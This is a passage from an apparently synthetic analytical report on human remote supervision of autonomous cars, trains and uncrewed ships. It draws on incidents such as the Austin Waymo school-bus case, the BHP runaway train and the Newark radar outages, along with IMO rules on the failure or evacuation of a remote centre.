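The remote staff's observations could still have helped others. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the accident, the engineer used data from the remote assistance centre to work out that the car had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath. Until then, Cruise's managers had apparently believed that it had stopped at the point of impact. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone at Cruise had asked the remote staff about the accident before the October interviews, and recommended consulting them promptly after any future accident.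 Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after its managers knew that it had not.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows a safer sequence. A Waymo car braked from 17 mph and hit a student, who fell and had minor injuries but was able to walk to the kerb. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb. The agent had time to help because the car did not try to clear the lane first. Staying in the lane can also cause problems, as the San Francisco blackout showed, but the case for waiting is much stronger after contact with a person.

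### The wrong answer to a stopped car

Waiting for a human only helps if the human gives the right answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

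Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

The agent provided remote assistance but did not take control of the car. The automation needed information from the agent, and the information it received was wrong. Without an answer, the car might have waited until the bus withdrew its stop arms, or it might have proceeded on its own, as other Waymo cars had apparently done in the incidents that led to a recall. Waymo had announced a software update for 3,067 vehicles over this problem in December 2025. On the known facts, however, the car had stopped correctly and the agent's answer made matters worse.

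The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No", and its preliminary findings do not include the response time or what was on the agent's screen. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could refer to either. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and inferred that the bus was not loading. Both explanations are speculative, but investigators could test them by showing other agents the same scene with different questions and with the passing traffic removed.

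One of the two possible mistakes is also far more dangerous than the other. If an agent wrongly says that the signals are active, the car waits longer than it needs to, but if she wrongly says that they are not, it may drive through a group of children. A system could therefore act on a single "Yes" but ask a second agent to confirm a "No". This would catch a slip of attention, but probably not an error caused by a poor camera image, because both agents would see the same image.

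In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years. The NTSB is also investigating a similar event in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Derailing a train from 1,500 kilometres away

On 5 November 2018, a remote centre in Perth faced a runaway train that was carrying iron ore towards Port Hedland in Western Australia for the mining company BHP. The train was not autonomous, but nobody was aboard because the driver had left it to look for a fault.

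The lead locomotive lost communication with a monitor at the end of the train, which triggered an automatic brake application, according to Mining Magazine's *ATSB releases first BHP derailment report*. The driver found a disconnected cable, and BHP sent a track crew to help secure the train with handbrakes. The driver was to start at the front and the crew at the rear, according to Safe to Work's *BHP crew stops wrong train in derailment incident*. But the crew went to a different train and began applying the handbrakes there, as The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019) reports.

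At about 4:40 am the loaded ore train rolled away. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in its preliminary investigation that it ran uncontrolled for about 91 kilometres. It reached 162 km/h, according to Rail Express. The controllers decided to send it through a crossover, a short connection between two parallel tracks, which it could not negotiate at speed. It derailed at about 5:26, and nobody was hurt. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and two kilometres of track, according to the ATSB's *Preliminary report released into runaway loaded ore train*.

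The controllers could not put a driver back on the train and evidently could not brake it from Perth, but they could still set the points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another. This worked because the points did not depend on the train's brakes, its damaged cable or anyone on board. IMO similarly wants a ship's override to be independent.

The derailment was probably the better outcome, because it stopped the train about 120 kilometres short of Port Hedland at a place the controllers had chosen. How much harm it prevented is unclear, because that depends on what lay ahead on the track and whether the train would have slowed down by itself. The controllers could also accept the wreck because nobody was aboard. The closest equivalent at sea might be running an uncrewed cargo ship onto a soft seabed before it reaches a busy harbour, which a ferry operator could rarely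 choose to do with passengers aboard.

The remote centre succeeded only after a series of earlier failures. In *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management*, a statement on its final report of March 2022, the ATSB advised railways to use a systems engineering approach when integrating complex systems, to find hazards before changes take effect. It criticised aspects of the drivers' rosters but did not conclude that fatigue had contributed to the runaway.

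### Time, information, controls and power to act

| | Nogales | San Francisco | Austin | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Probably enough for the checklist; about 17 minutes from engine stop to impact | 1.83 seconds from the impact until the car moved again | No fixed limit, because the car had stopped | 46 minutes |
| Information | Frozen data, then an alarm tone that did not identify the fault | A recording within seconds; what staff saw is disputed | Enough for the car to ask; the agent's view is not yet public | A clear emergency, after a mix-up over which train to secure |
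| State of the controls | Fuel lever set to stop the engine | No transfer; software had chosen to pull over | Car stopped and waiting for an answer | Nobody aboard and the train rolling |
| Power to act | Full control, including the fuel supply | Too little time to use any power the staff had | Could supply the answer that released the car | Could set the route |
| Effect of the remote human | Worse | None on the car's movement | Worse, but no crash | Probably better |

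A shortage of time was decisive only in San Francisco. In Austin the agent could have taken another minute to look at the bus, and at Nogales the pilot could have worked through his checklist. More time would not have helped either of them unless something had prompted them to use it. Extra time did help participants in the NTNU simulator experiment, but they knew they were handling an emergency, whereas the agent in Austin may have thought she was answering a routine question.

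The state of the controls is easy to overlook because response-time measurements do not capture it. The Nogales pilot had to know both what the aircraft was doing and what the second console would command as soon as it took control. A simulator run that starts with all the controls set correctly cannot test this. Researchers could test it with little extra work by leaving one lever, heading or speed setting wrong on the receiving console and recording how many operators notice before they take control.

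The Nogales pilot had far more control over his aircraft than the controllers in Perth had over the train, but using some of that control stopped the engine. The controllers' only option was crude, but its effect was easy to predict. A ship's emergency controls could likewise include a few simple commands, such as stopping the propeller or dropping the anchor, that do the same thing from every console.

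### Uncrewed vessels in the accident files

No official investigation published so far appears to reconstruct a takeover, failed or successful, on an uncrewed ship supervised from a remote centre. The nearest cases involve small craft, and the remote operator's role is not yet clear in any of them.

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a rowing boat on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water before the impact, and the rowing boat was a total loss. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, which summarises the US Coast Guard's investigation, reports that the test required the crew to disable the vessel's anti-collision system. With it off, the main remaining safeguard was a reduced crew watching from another boat nearby, and they did not prevent the collision. They were supervising from the water rather than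 from a remote operations centre, and the summary does not establish whether anyone tried to take control.

A second collision may provide better evidence. Riviera reports that the uncrewed survey vessel *X-18* and the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* collided at a wind farm off the English coast on 19 September 2025, and that the MAIB opened an investigation. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, seems to describe the same event without naming the vessels. According to CHIRP, the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's glare and did not see the low uncrewed vessel, which sank at once. A full investigation could establish whether the uncrewed vessel had detected the other and alerted its operator, and whether the operator had time to respond.

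CHIRP has also published a report of a near miss involving uncrewed vessels in a busy port. Because no collision occurred, an accident investigator might never have investigated it. In its comments, CHIRP treats it as a rule that a remote operator may control only one vessel at a time. This is much stricter than the plans for one person to supervise six ships.

### Why successful interventions leave little trace

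Accident files on remote centres will omit most successful corrections, as files on crewed ships do, because when an operator takes control and steers around a fishing boat, there is no accident to investigate. Interventions therefore fail far more often in accident reports than in a remote centre's ordinary operations.

Failure rates calculated from accident investigations can be far too high, because investigators examine a larger share of failures than of successes. Suppose remote operators intervene 10,000 times and fail in 100 cases, a failure rate of 1%. Investigators examine one failure in five, because the others cause no serious harm, and one success in 2,000. They would then examine 20 failures and about five successes, a failure rate of about 80%.

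failures investigated = 100 ÷ 5 = 20

successes investigated = 9,900 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 5

Failures then make up 80% of the files. If operators became twice as likely to fail, the share would rise only to about 89%, so it would be a poor indicator that the centres had become much more dangerous. The number of files would be a better warning, but only for someone who also knew the number of interventions.

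The same problem applies to the four cases above. The remote human made matters worse in two of them, but this does not show how often that happens. When an agent correctly tells a car that a school bus is loading, the car keeps waiting, and investigators have no reason to study it. The good work that investigators do record tends to come after an accident, as when the agent in Santa Monica called for help.

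Accident files may also understate how often transfers go wrong, because failures that cause no harm can go unrecorded. The school bus in Austin had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district reported the incidents. On a street without such cameras, the same wrong answer might have gone unnoticed. If a remote operator briefly turns a ship the wrong way on an empty ocean, the error is even less likely to be noticed unless someone reads the ship's logs.

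After Nogales, the NTSB asked the US aviation regulator to require every drone operator to report, within 30 days, all malfunctions and incidents that affect safety, and to analyse them. It also wanted operators to record telephone calls with air traffic controllers, other drone pilots and support staff. Under rules like these, operators would have to report a frozen console whether it led to a crash or the pilot replaced it without trouble.

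The Nogales station already had part of such a record. Its log listed 16 console freezes involving the aircraft since December 2005. The accident happened on the aircraft's 118th flight, so consoles had frozen on average at least once every seven or eight flights. But the log contained no supporting data on the causes. If it had also recorded how each freeze ended, the NTSB could have counted how often pilots had switched consoles with the fuel lever in the right place, and how often someone had caught it in the wrong place.

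## Evacuation or failure of the remote centre

A fire, flood or gas leak could force everyone out of a remote centre while its ships are still moving. The Nogales pilot, by contrast, lost the use of two consoles but never had to leave the control station. There seems to be no public account of such an evacuation at a ship centre, though designers and inspectors expect that one could happen. The CRIOP workshop by Park and colleagues named a fire in the centre as a critical scenario. *USV remote operation centre inspection* (2025), a checklist from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), has a heading for fire and flooding. Without a known case, the best evidence comes from working through an evacuation on paper and from cases where other industries have lost control rooms.

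### Twelve ships and three minutes

Suppose three operators each supervise four ships. Handing one ship to a backup centre takes four minutes, because the receiving operator has to learn its position, traffic, plan and faults. If a fire breaks out and everyone must leave the building within three minutes, the operators won't have time to hand over even one ship.

| Time since the alarm | At the two centres | Twelve ships |
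|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The fire alarm sounds | The automation steers eleven ships, and an operator steers the twelfth |
| 0:30 | The shift leader sees smoke and orders everyone to leave | No change |
| 0:45 | The shift leader calls the backup centre, and the operators choose an instruction for each ship | The ships begin to confirm their instructions |
| 2:00 | The last operator slows the twelfth ship, turns it clear of traffic and releases it | The automation steers all twelve |
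| 2:15 | The operators leave their desks | Each ship follows its instruction |
| 3:00 | The building is empty, and three backup operators start on the first three ships | All twelve depend on their automation |
| 7:00 | The backup operators understand the first three ships | Nine ships still have no informed human |
| 19:00 | The backup operators understand the last three ships | Every ship has a human fallback again |

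No handover is completed, because even one that began when the alarm sounded would end a minute after the deadline. Adding operators would not help, since each handover would still take four minutes. If a handover took only one minute, three operators could transfer three ships between 0:45 and 2:15, but the other nine would still be without an operator.

The operators should therefore not start a handover that they cannot finish. An interrupted handover wastes time and may leave each centre thinking that the other controls the ship. They can instead choose quickly between letting the ship continue alone and sending it into a fallback state. Each operator has about 19 seconds per ship for this choice, which is too short to plot a new route, so the options must already be on the screen.

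The ship that an operator is steering manually is probably in the most danger. She may have taken control because the automation had no safe plan, and now she has to return control to it. Before she does, she should use her remaining time to put the ship in a simpler situation, for instance by slowing down and turning away from traffic.

The backup centre's schedule is optimistic. Its operators start taking over the ships at 3:00 without a briefing, although the captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues valued a spoken handover. If the backup centre had only one free operator, the last ship would wait until 51:00. If its staff first had to drive there from home, even the first ship would wait much longer. At twelve knots, a ship covers more than three nautical miles in the 16 minutes between 3:00 and 19:00, so the backup operators should start with the ships in the most difficult waters.

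In a real fire, nobody knows in advance how long they have. An operator who feels responsible for four ships may stay too long, so the centre needs a firm rule that people leave when ordered to. If each false alarm stopped twelve ships, operators would learn to wait for smoke before acting. An instruction they can cancel, such as "slow down and enter the fallback state in five minutes unless I return", would make it easier to act early.

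An explosion or a sudden power cut would leave the operators no time to act. The ships therefore have to be able to reach safety without any action from the operators, which requires each ship to detect when nobody is supervising it. Crewed ships already have a similar safeguard, a bridge watch alarm that goes off if the officer does not respond at set intervals of 3 to 12 minutes. A remote version could alert the backup centre first and then start the fallback state. With a 12-minute interval, however, a ship travelling at twelve knots could go 2.4 nautical miles before the alarm started.

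### What IMO requires when a centre fails

Under paragraph 18.2.2 of IMO's MASS Code, centres should be arranged so that neither their failure nor their recovery leads to an unsafe state or an intolerable risk on or around a ship. Each of the twelve ships must therefore either be approved to continue without the centre or be able to enter a fallback state on its own.

This closes part of the gap in the general rules on entering a fallback state without human help, but only if an evacuation counts as a failure. IMO defines failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its function. An empty centre cannot supervise ships even if all its computers are running, so an evacuation should count. A designer who thinks only of broken equipment could easily miss this.

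Under paragraph 18.2.5, operators must be able to transfer a ship safely during an emergency at the centre. Control must never be possible from two places at once, the ship must stay under control during the transfer, and both the ship and the centre must show clearly where control lies. In the worked case, the operators cannot complete a transfer in time, so a company that relied on such transfers alone would not meet the first requirement. The company could meet it by having the automation steer the ship until the backup centre takes control after the evacuation.

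Paragraph 12.4.3 covers a centre whose security has been compromised. The company needs a separate mechanism to isolate the centre and shut down its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state until it has a secure connection to a secure centre, or someone takes control at another location, possibly on the ship. The compromised centre may reconnect only after the company has checked that it is secure. IMO wrote this for security breaches, but the same steps make sense after a fire, because firefighters, contractors or intruders may be in the control room while operators are still logged in to the consoles.

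A flag state may waive the rules on failure and transfer, but not the security rules. However, it would be strange to waive the chapter on remote operations for a ship operated from a remote centre.

A backup centre is not mandatory, but IMO asks the company to describe how many centres it has, what redundancy they provide and when control may pass between them. A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and each ship's record lists the centres approved for it. A company that loses its centre therefore cannot use another company's centre unless that centre is already certified and approved for its ships. A backup centre for twelve ships, for example, would need twelve certificates before an emergency.

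It is also unclear who is the master during the evacuation. The IMO wants a ship to have a master at all times, but only one who already understands the ship. From 3:00 until the backup centre is ready, the old master is outside without controls and the new one is not yet prepared. The portable device that Øie and colleagues proposed would at least let the old master order a ship to stop.

### Taking control from an empty room

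In an ordinary transfer, one centre releases the ship and the other accepts it. After an evacuation, nobody is left to release it. If the ship requires a release, the backup centre cannot take control. If the ship accepts any claim from the backup centre, both centres may end up steering it.

Even without a fire, two centres could end up commanding the same ships if the line between them breaks while both are staffed. Operators at the backup centre may be unable to tell a broken line from an empty building. If they assume the main centre is empty, they take over its ships while its operators are still sending commands.

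The ship is in a better position to settle the matter, because commands from both centres have to reach it. It could do this in several ways.

| How control passes | Works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The main centre releases the ship | An operator has time to do so | The building is already empty |
| The backup centre takes it without a release | The main centre is empty | The main centre is still staffed |
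| Control expires unless an operator renews it | The operators have left but the computers are still running | The software renews it automatically |
| The ship gives the main centre 20 seconds to object to the backup centre's claim | The main centre is empty, or its operators are alert | An intruder at the main centre objects, or a busy operator misses the message |

A combination of the last two would probably work best. The ship would give an operator who has recently confirmed her presence a short time to object, and would otherwise let the backup centre take control at once. Both the confirmation and the objection should require a deliberate human action, because a computer in an empty room can answer messages for hours. To deal with an intruder who objects, the company needs the separate isolation mechanism.

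The ship also has to ignore commands that arrive late. It could do this by numbering each period of control. For example, the main centre's commands carry the number 41. When the backup centre takes over, the ship issues the number 42 and rejects every command with a lower number. If a course change from the main centre then arrives after a half-minute network delay, it has no effect. This would prevent one of Park and Kim's loss scenarios, in which an outdated command turns a ship onto the wrong route.

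Numbering does not protect the ship from a wrong command sent by the centre in control. The backup console may show an old speed setting or a different heading, much like the fuel lever at Nogales, so the ship should keep its present settings until the new operator deliberately changes them.

The same problem returns when the main centre reopens, because its computers may restart with the settings they had before the fire and try to resume control. They should start in receive-only mode, and the operators should then take back one ship at a time through an ordinary handover. There is no need to hurry, since the backup centre is already supervising the ships.

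### Slow down, hold position, anchor or continue

None of the available fallback states is safe everywhere.

| Fallback state | What the ship needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Working engine and steering, and enough speed to steer | Narrow channels with strong wind or current; traffic that expects the ship to keep its speed |
| Hold position | Thrusters, accurate positioning and continuous power | Wind or current stronger than the thrusters; busy channels |
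| Anchor | Suitable depth, a bottom that holds and room to swing | Deep water; storms; places with cables or pipelines on the seabed |
| Continue to a safe place | An approved route, working sensors and collision avoidance | Traffic that the automation cannot handle; a full or closed destination |

Slowing down is the easiest option and gives the backup centre more time, but it does not end the emergency, because the ship is still moving among other ships. It can also make steering harder. In a one-knot current across a channel, a ship making twelve knots through the water has to point about 5 degrees into the current to stay on course, while a ship making four knots has to point more than 14 degrees into it. An 80-metre ship then takes up about 20 metres of extra width at four knots, compared with 7 metres at twelve.

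Holding position works well for a small ferry with several thrusters. Many cargo ships have only one propeller and one rudder, so they can't stay in place in a crosswind. A ship that can hold position uses power the whole time, so holding for an hour is much easier than holding for a week.

An anchored ship needs far less power and can wait much longer, but it swings around its anchor as the wind and tide change. An 80-metre ship with 150 metres of chain out may swing in a circle with a radius of up to about 230 metres, which would block many channels. The anchor may also drag, as *Viking Sky*'s did, and nobody would be at the centre to notice.

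Continuing to a safe place leaves the ship in the best final position, but it relies on the automation for longest. Under IMO's code, the navigation system should not be able to change the voyage plan without the master's approval. If nobody is at the centre, the ship cannot get approval for a detour to an anchorage, so the master has to approve the detours before departure, together with the main route.

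The right fallback state depends on where the ship is when the centre fails, so the company has to choose separately for each part of the voyage. In IMO's template for the ship's record, companies list the conditions for entering each fallback state, any differences between phases of the voyage, and the order in which the ship should try the states. For the container ship, the company might specify that it should continue in open water, slow down near the coast, and go to a named anchorage when the ship is within five miles of the harbour.

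The ship must notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. After an evacuation nobody would be there to receive the message, so the ship should also send it to the backup centre and to the vessel traffic service, which monitors shipping near a port from shore. The ship could also transmit a standard signal, like the lost-link code that drones use, so that nearby ships would know what it is about to do.

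Ships with passengers need more than a safe position. DNV, formerly DNV GL, has described a concept in which people ashore supervise ten small passenger ferries with no crew. If the centre failed, all ten might hold position, but nobody would answer the passengers, one of whom could be having a heart attack. On a short crossing, continuing to the nearest quay and opening the gate is probably better than stopping, as long as the ferry can dock itself.

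### Several ships in one channel

A fallback state that is safe for one ship may be dangerous if several ships enter it at once. Robotaxis blocked streets this way when they stopped together in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose four of the twelve ships are following each other through a channel at ten knots when the centre fails. The first is empty and can stop within 0.3 nautical miles. The second is 0.5 miles behind, heavily loaded, and needs 0.9 miles to stop. If both begin to stop at the same moment, the second has only 0.8 miles before it reaches the first, so it must steer around it or hit it.

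gap after stopping = 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.1 nautical miles

If the first ship continued at full speed for one more minute, it would gain 0.17 miles, and the second would stop about 120 metres behind it. That is still uncomfortably close, and both ships would block the channel. Crewed ships behind them would have to stop too, and a tug or fire boat might not get through.

It would be better for ships already in the channel to leave it, starting with the first, while ships that have not entered stay outside. The centre should assign each ship a separate place to wait before it enters the channel, because if all four choose the nearest anchorage, they may swing into each other. The centre could also limit how many of its ships are in the channel at once. This would add some time to every voyage, but fewer ships would be in the channel without remote operators if the centre failed or was evacuated.

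The MASS Code has no specific provision for this case. IMO requires a ship's risk assessment to consider events that affect several of the ship's systems together, and a centre with several ships needs a joint staffing plan. But each ship is approved separately, so inspectors could each find that stopping in the channel is acceptable for one ship without anyone checking what happens if four stop there at once. The flag states that approve the joint plan would be well placed to check this, since they already have to consider the centre's ships together.

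### The Chicago fire of 2014

On 26 September 2014, a contract employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deliberately set fire to the air traffic control centre in Aurora, Illinois, which handles high-altitude traffic around Chicago. The fire destroyed critical telecommunications equipment, according to *FAA’s Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The centre could not control traffic for more than two weeks. Airlines and others delayed or cancelled thousands of flights, and the aviation industry reportedly lost over $350 million, according to the audit.

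Chicago's two main airports, O'Hare and Midway, had to close. The Chicago Sun-Times reported that the FAA's contingency plans for the centre contained no procedures for transferring its airspace to other facilities, and that the agency fell back on an outdated plan from 2008. Other centres had trained controllers and working radar, but the FAA had no agreed way to divide the work among them. A shipping company could likewise have a second centre and still not know which operator there should take over which ship.

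The FAA defended its response and pointed out that it had restored most air service despite the damage, according to ABC7 Chicago. This is compatible with the auditors' finding, because the time until somebody else can do a lost centre's work differs from the time until the centre itself is working again. For ships at sea, how soon somebody else can take over matters far more, but the time needed to restore the centre determines how long the backup centre must carry a double workload.

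The person who set the fire had legitimate access to the building, so the event was also a security breach. A shift leader who smells smoke in a remote centre for ships cannot know whether the cause is a faulty cable or sabotage. Isolating the centre after every evacuation is therefore safer than waiting for investigators to determine which rules apply.

After the fire, the FAA set a goal of restoring 90% of capacity at the 30 busiest airports within 24 hours of a major disruption. More than two years later, auditors found that its facilities were not yet fully prepared, partly because controllers lacked the necessary training, according to AIN's *DOT Watchdog* (2017). The new plans were an improvement, but staff who have never practised them may be unable to carry them out.

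### Ninety seconds without radar at Newark

In July 2024, the FAA moved control of the airspace around Newark airport, near New York, from a facility on Long Island to one in Philadelphia, citing chronic understaffing at the old facility. Another FAA facility on Long Island still processed the radar data and sent it to Philadelphia, according to FLYING's *Newark Airport Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage*. The controllers in Philadelphia therefore depended on a long connection back to Long Island.

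On 28 April 2025, that connection failed, and the controllers in Philadelphia lost radar and radio contact for 90 seconds. AIN (2025) attributes the outage to a burnt copper wire. A second line should have taken over, but an FAA official told senators that it "did not kick in like it was designed to do" (Bloomberg Government, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). On 9 May the controllers lost radar again for about 90 seconds, and AIN reports that both the main and backup communications had failed. On 19 May they lost their radio frequencies for about two seconds, though the FAA said all aircraft remained safely separated (Yané and Aguirre, *FAA*, 2025).

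These outages are a warning to anyone planning a backup centre for ships. If all data from the ships passes through a server room in the main building, a fire there can also cut off the backup centre's data, however far away the centre is. The backup centre needs its own connection to each ship. The company also has to test this connection under full load with the main one switched off, because a standby line can be faulty for months without anyone noticing.

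Muntean reports in *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes* that on 9 May a controller told a cargo flight he was handing it off because the screens had gone black again. His radio evidently still worked, so he could use it to make up for the missing radar. Similarly, a remote operator who loses her camera images may still be able to send a simple command, and it would help if her screen showed which commands still work.

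The people took much longer to recover than the equipment. After the April outage, some controllers took trauma leave, and the airport had delays, staffing gaps and a reduced schedule, according to AIN's *Newark ATC Failures Led to Need for Controller Trauma Leave, FAA Says* (2025). Similarly, some operators who had to abandon control of twelve moving ships to escape a fire may be in no condition to continue their shift at the backup centre, even if the company had planned for them to do so.

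### How long ships may be on their own

The recovery times range from two seconds to more than two weeks. The last column of the table shows how far a ship would travel in that time at twelve knots.

| Event or target | Time to recovery | Distance at twelve knots |
|---|---|---|
| Newark, 19 May 2025 | About 2 seconds | 12 metres |
| Newark, 28 April and 9 May 2025 | About 90 seconds each | 0.3 nautical miles |
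| Illustrative evacuation, last of the twelve ships | 16 minutes from an empty building | 3.2 nautical miles |
| North American grid standard | At most 2 hours | 24 nautical miles |
| FAA goal after the Chicago fire | 24 hours for 90% of capacity | 288 nautical miles |
| Chicago centre, 2014 | More than two weeks | More than 4,000 nautical miles |

A fallback state has to last until remote supervision resumes. Most ships in open water could continue through a 90-second outage, and slowing down may be enough for a 16-minute one. If nobody can take over for a day, a ship near the coast needs an anchorage or a port, and after two weeks even an anchored ship may run short of power. A company that plans only for its ships to hold position is therefore assuming it can restore supervision fairly soon.

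Electricity grids offer a model for a stricter rule. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard EOP-008-2 requires major grid operators to have a backup that does not depend on their main control centre, and to be able to switch to it within two hours. Once a year they must test their backup plan, measure how long the switch takes and run on the backup for at least two hours. A two-hour switch would be far too slow for ships in a busy strait, but IMO could adopt the same approach with a shorter limit for each type of water.

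The comparison with aviation is limited because the aircraft around Chicago and Newark had pilots aboard. When pilots lose contact with controllers, they first continue on the path they were last given. If the outage lasts, they broadcast their position to other aircraft, according to WHYY's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport*. Continuing as instructed is reasonable for a pilot, who can still look out of the window and change course. Park and Kim list much the same behaviour as a hazard for a ship that has lost contact, because an uncrewed ship may have nobody to notice that the last command is no longer safe. The precedents are therefore good evidence of how centres fail and how long they take to recover, but not evidence that twelve uncrewed ships would stay safe during an outage.

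Researchers have paid little attention to the remote centre itself, and Neurohr and colleagues point out that only a few hazard analyses of automated ships explicitly consider it. *Adapting High Reliability Management Framework for Enhancing Resilience in Autonomous Ships* (Koo and Utne, 2025) reviews 15 journal articles. Ten of the works it cites support the need for situation awareness, and only six concern recovery. Operators evacuating a centre would face what the review calls "just-for-now" conditions, in which events move fast, few options remain, and one error can lead to others. The review recommends flexible procedures and emergency management systems for such conditions, but nobody has yet tested these recommendations in a centre.

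A drill could test some of them at little risk. The company would put a qualified crew on every ship and then, without warning, order the operators out of the main centre. Observers would record when each ship detected that nobody was supervising it, which fallback state it selected, and when a backup operator could correctly describe its situation. The company should report the time for the last ship. It should also run the drill with no warning period, the main centre's power and network switched off, and several ships in the same channel.
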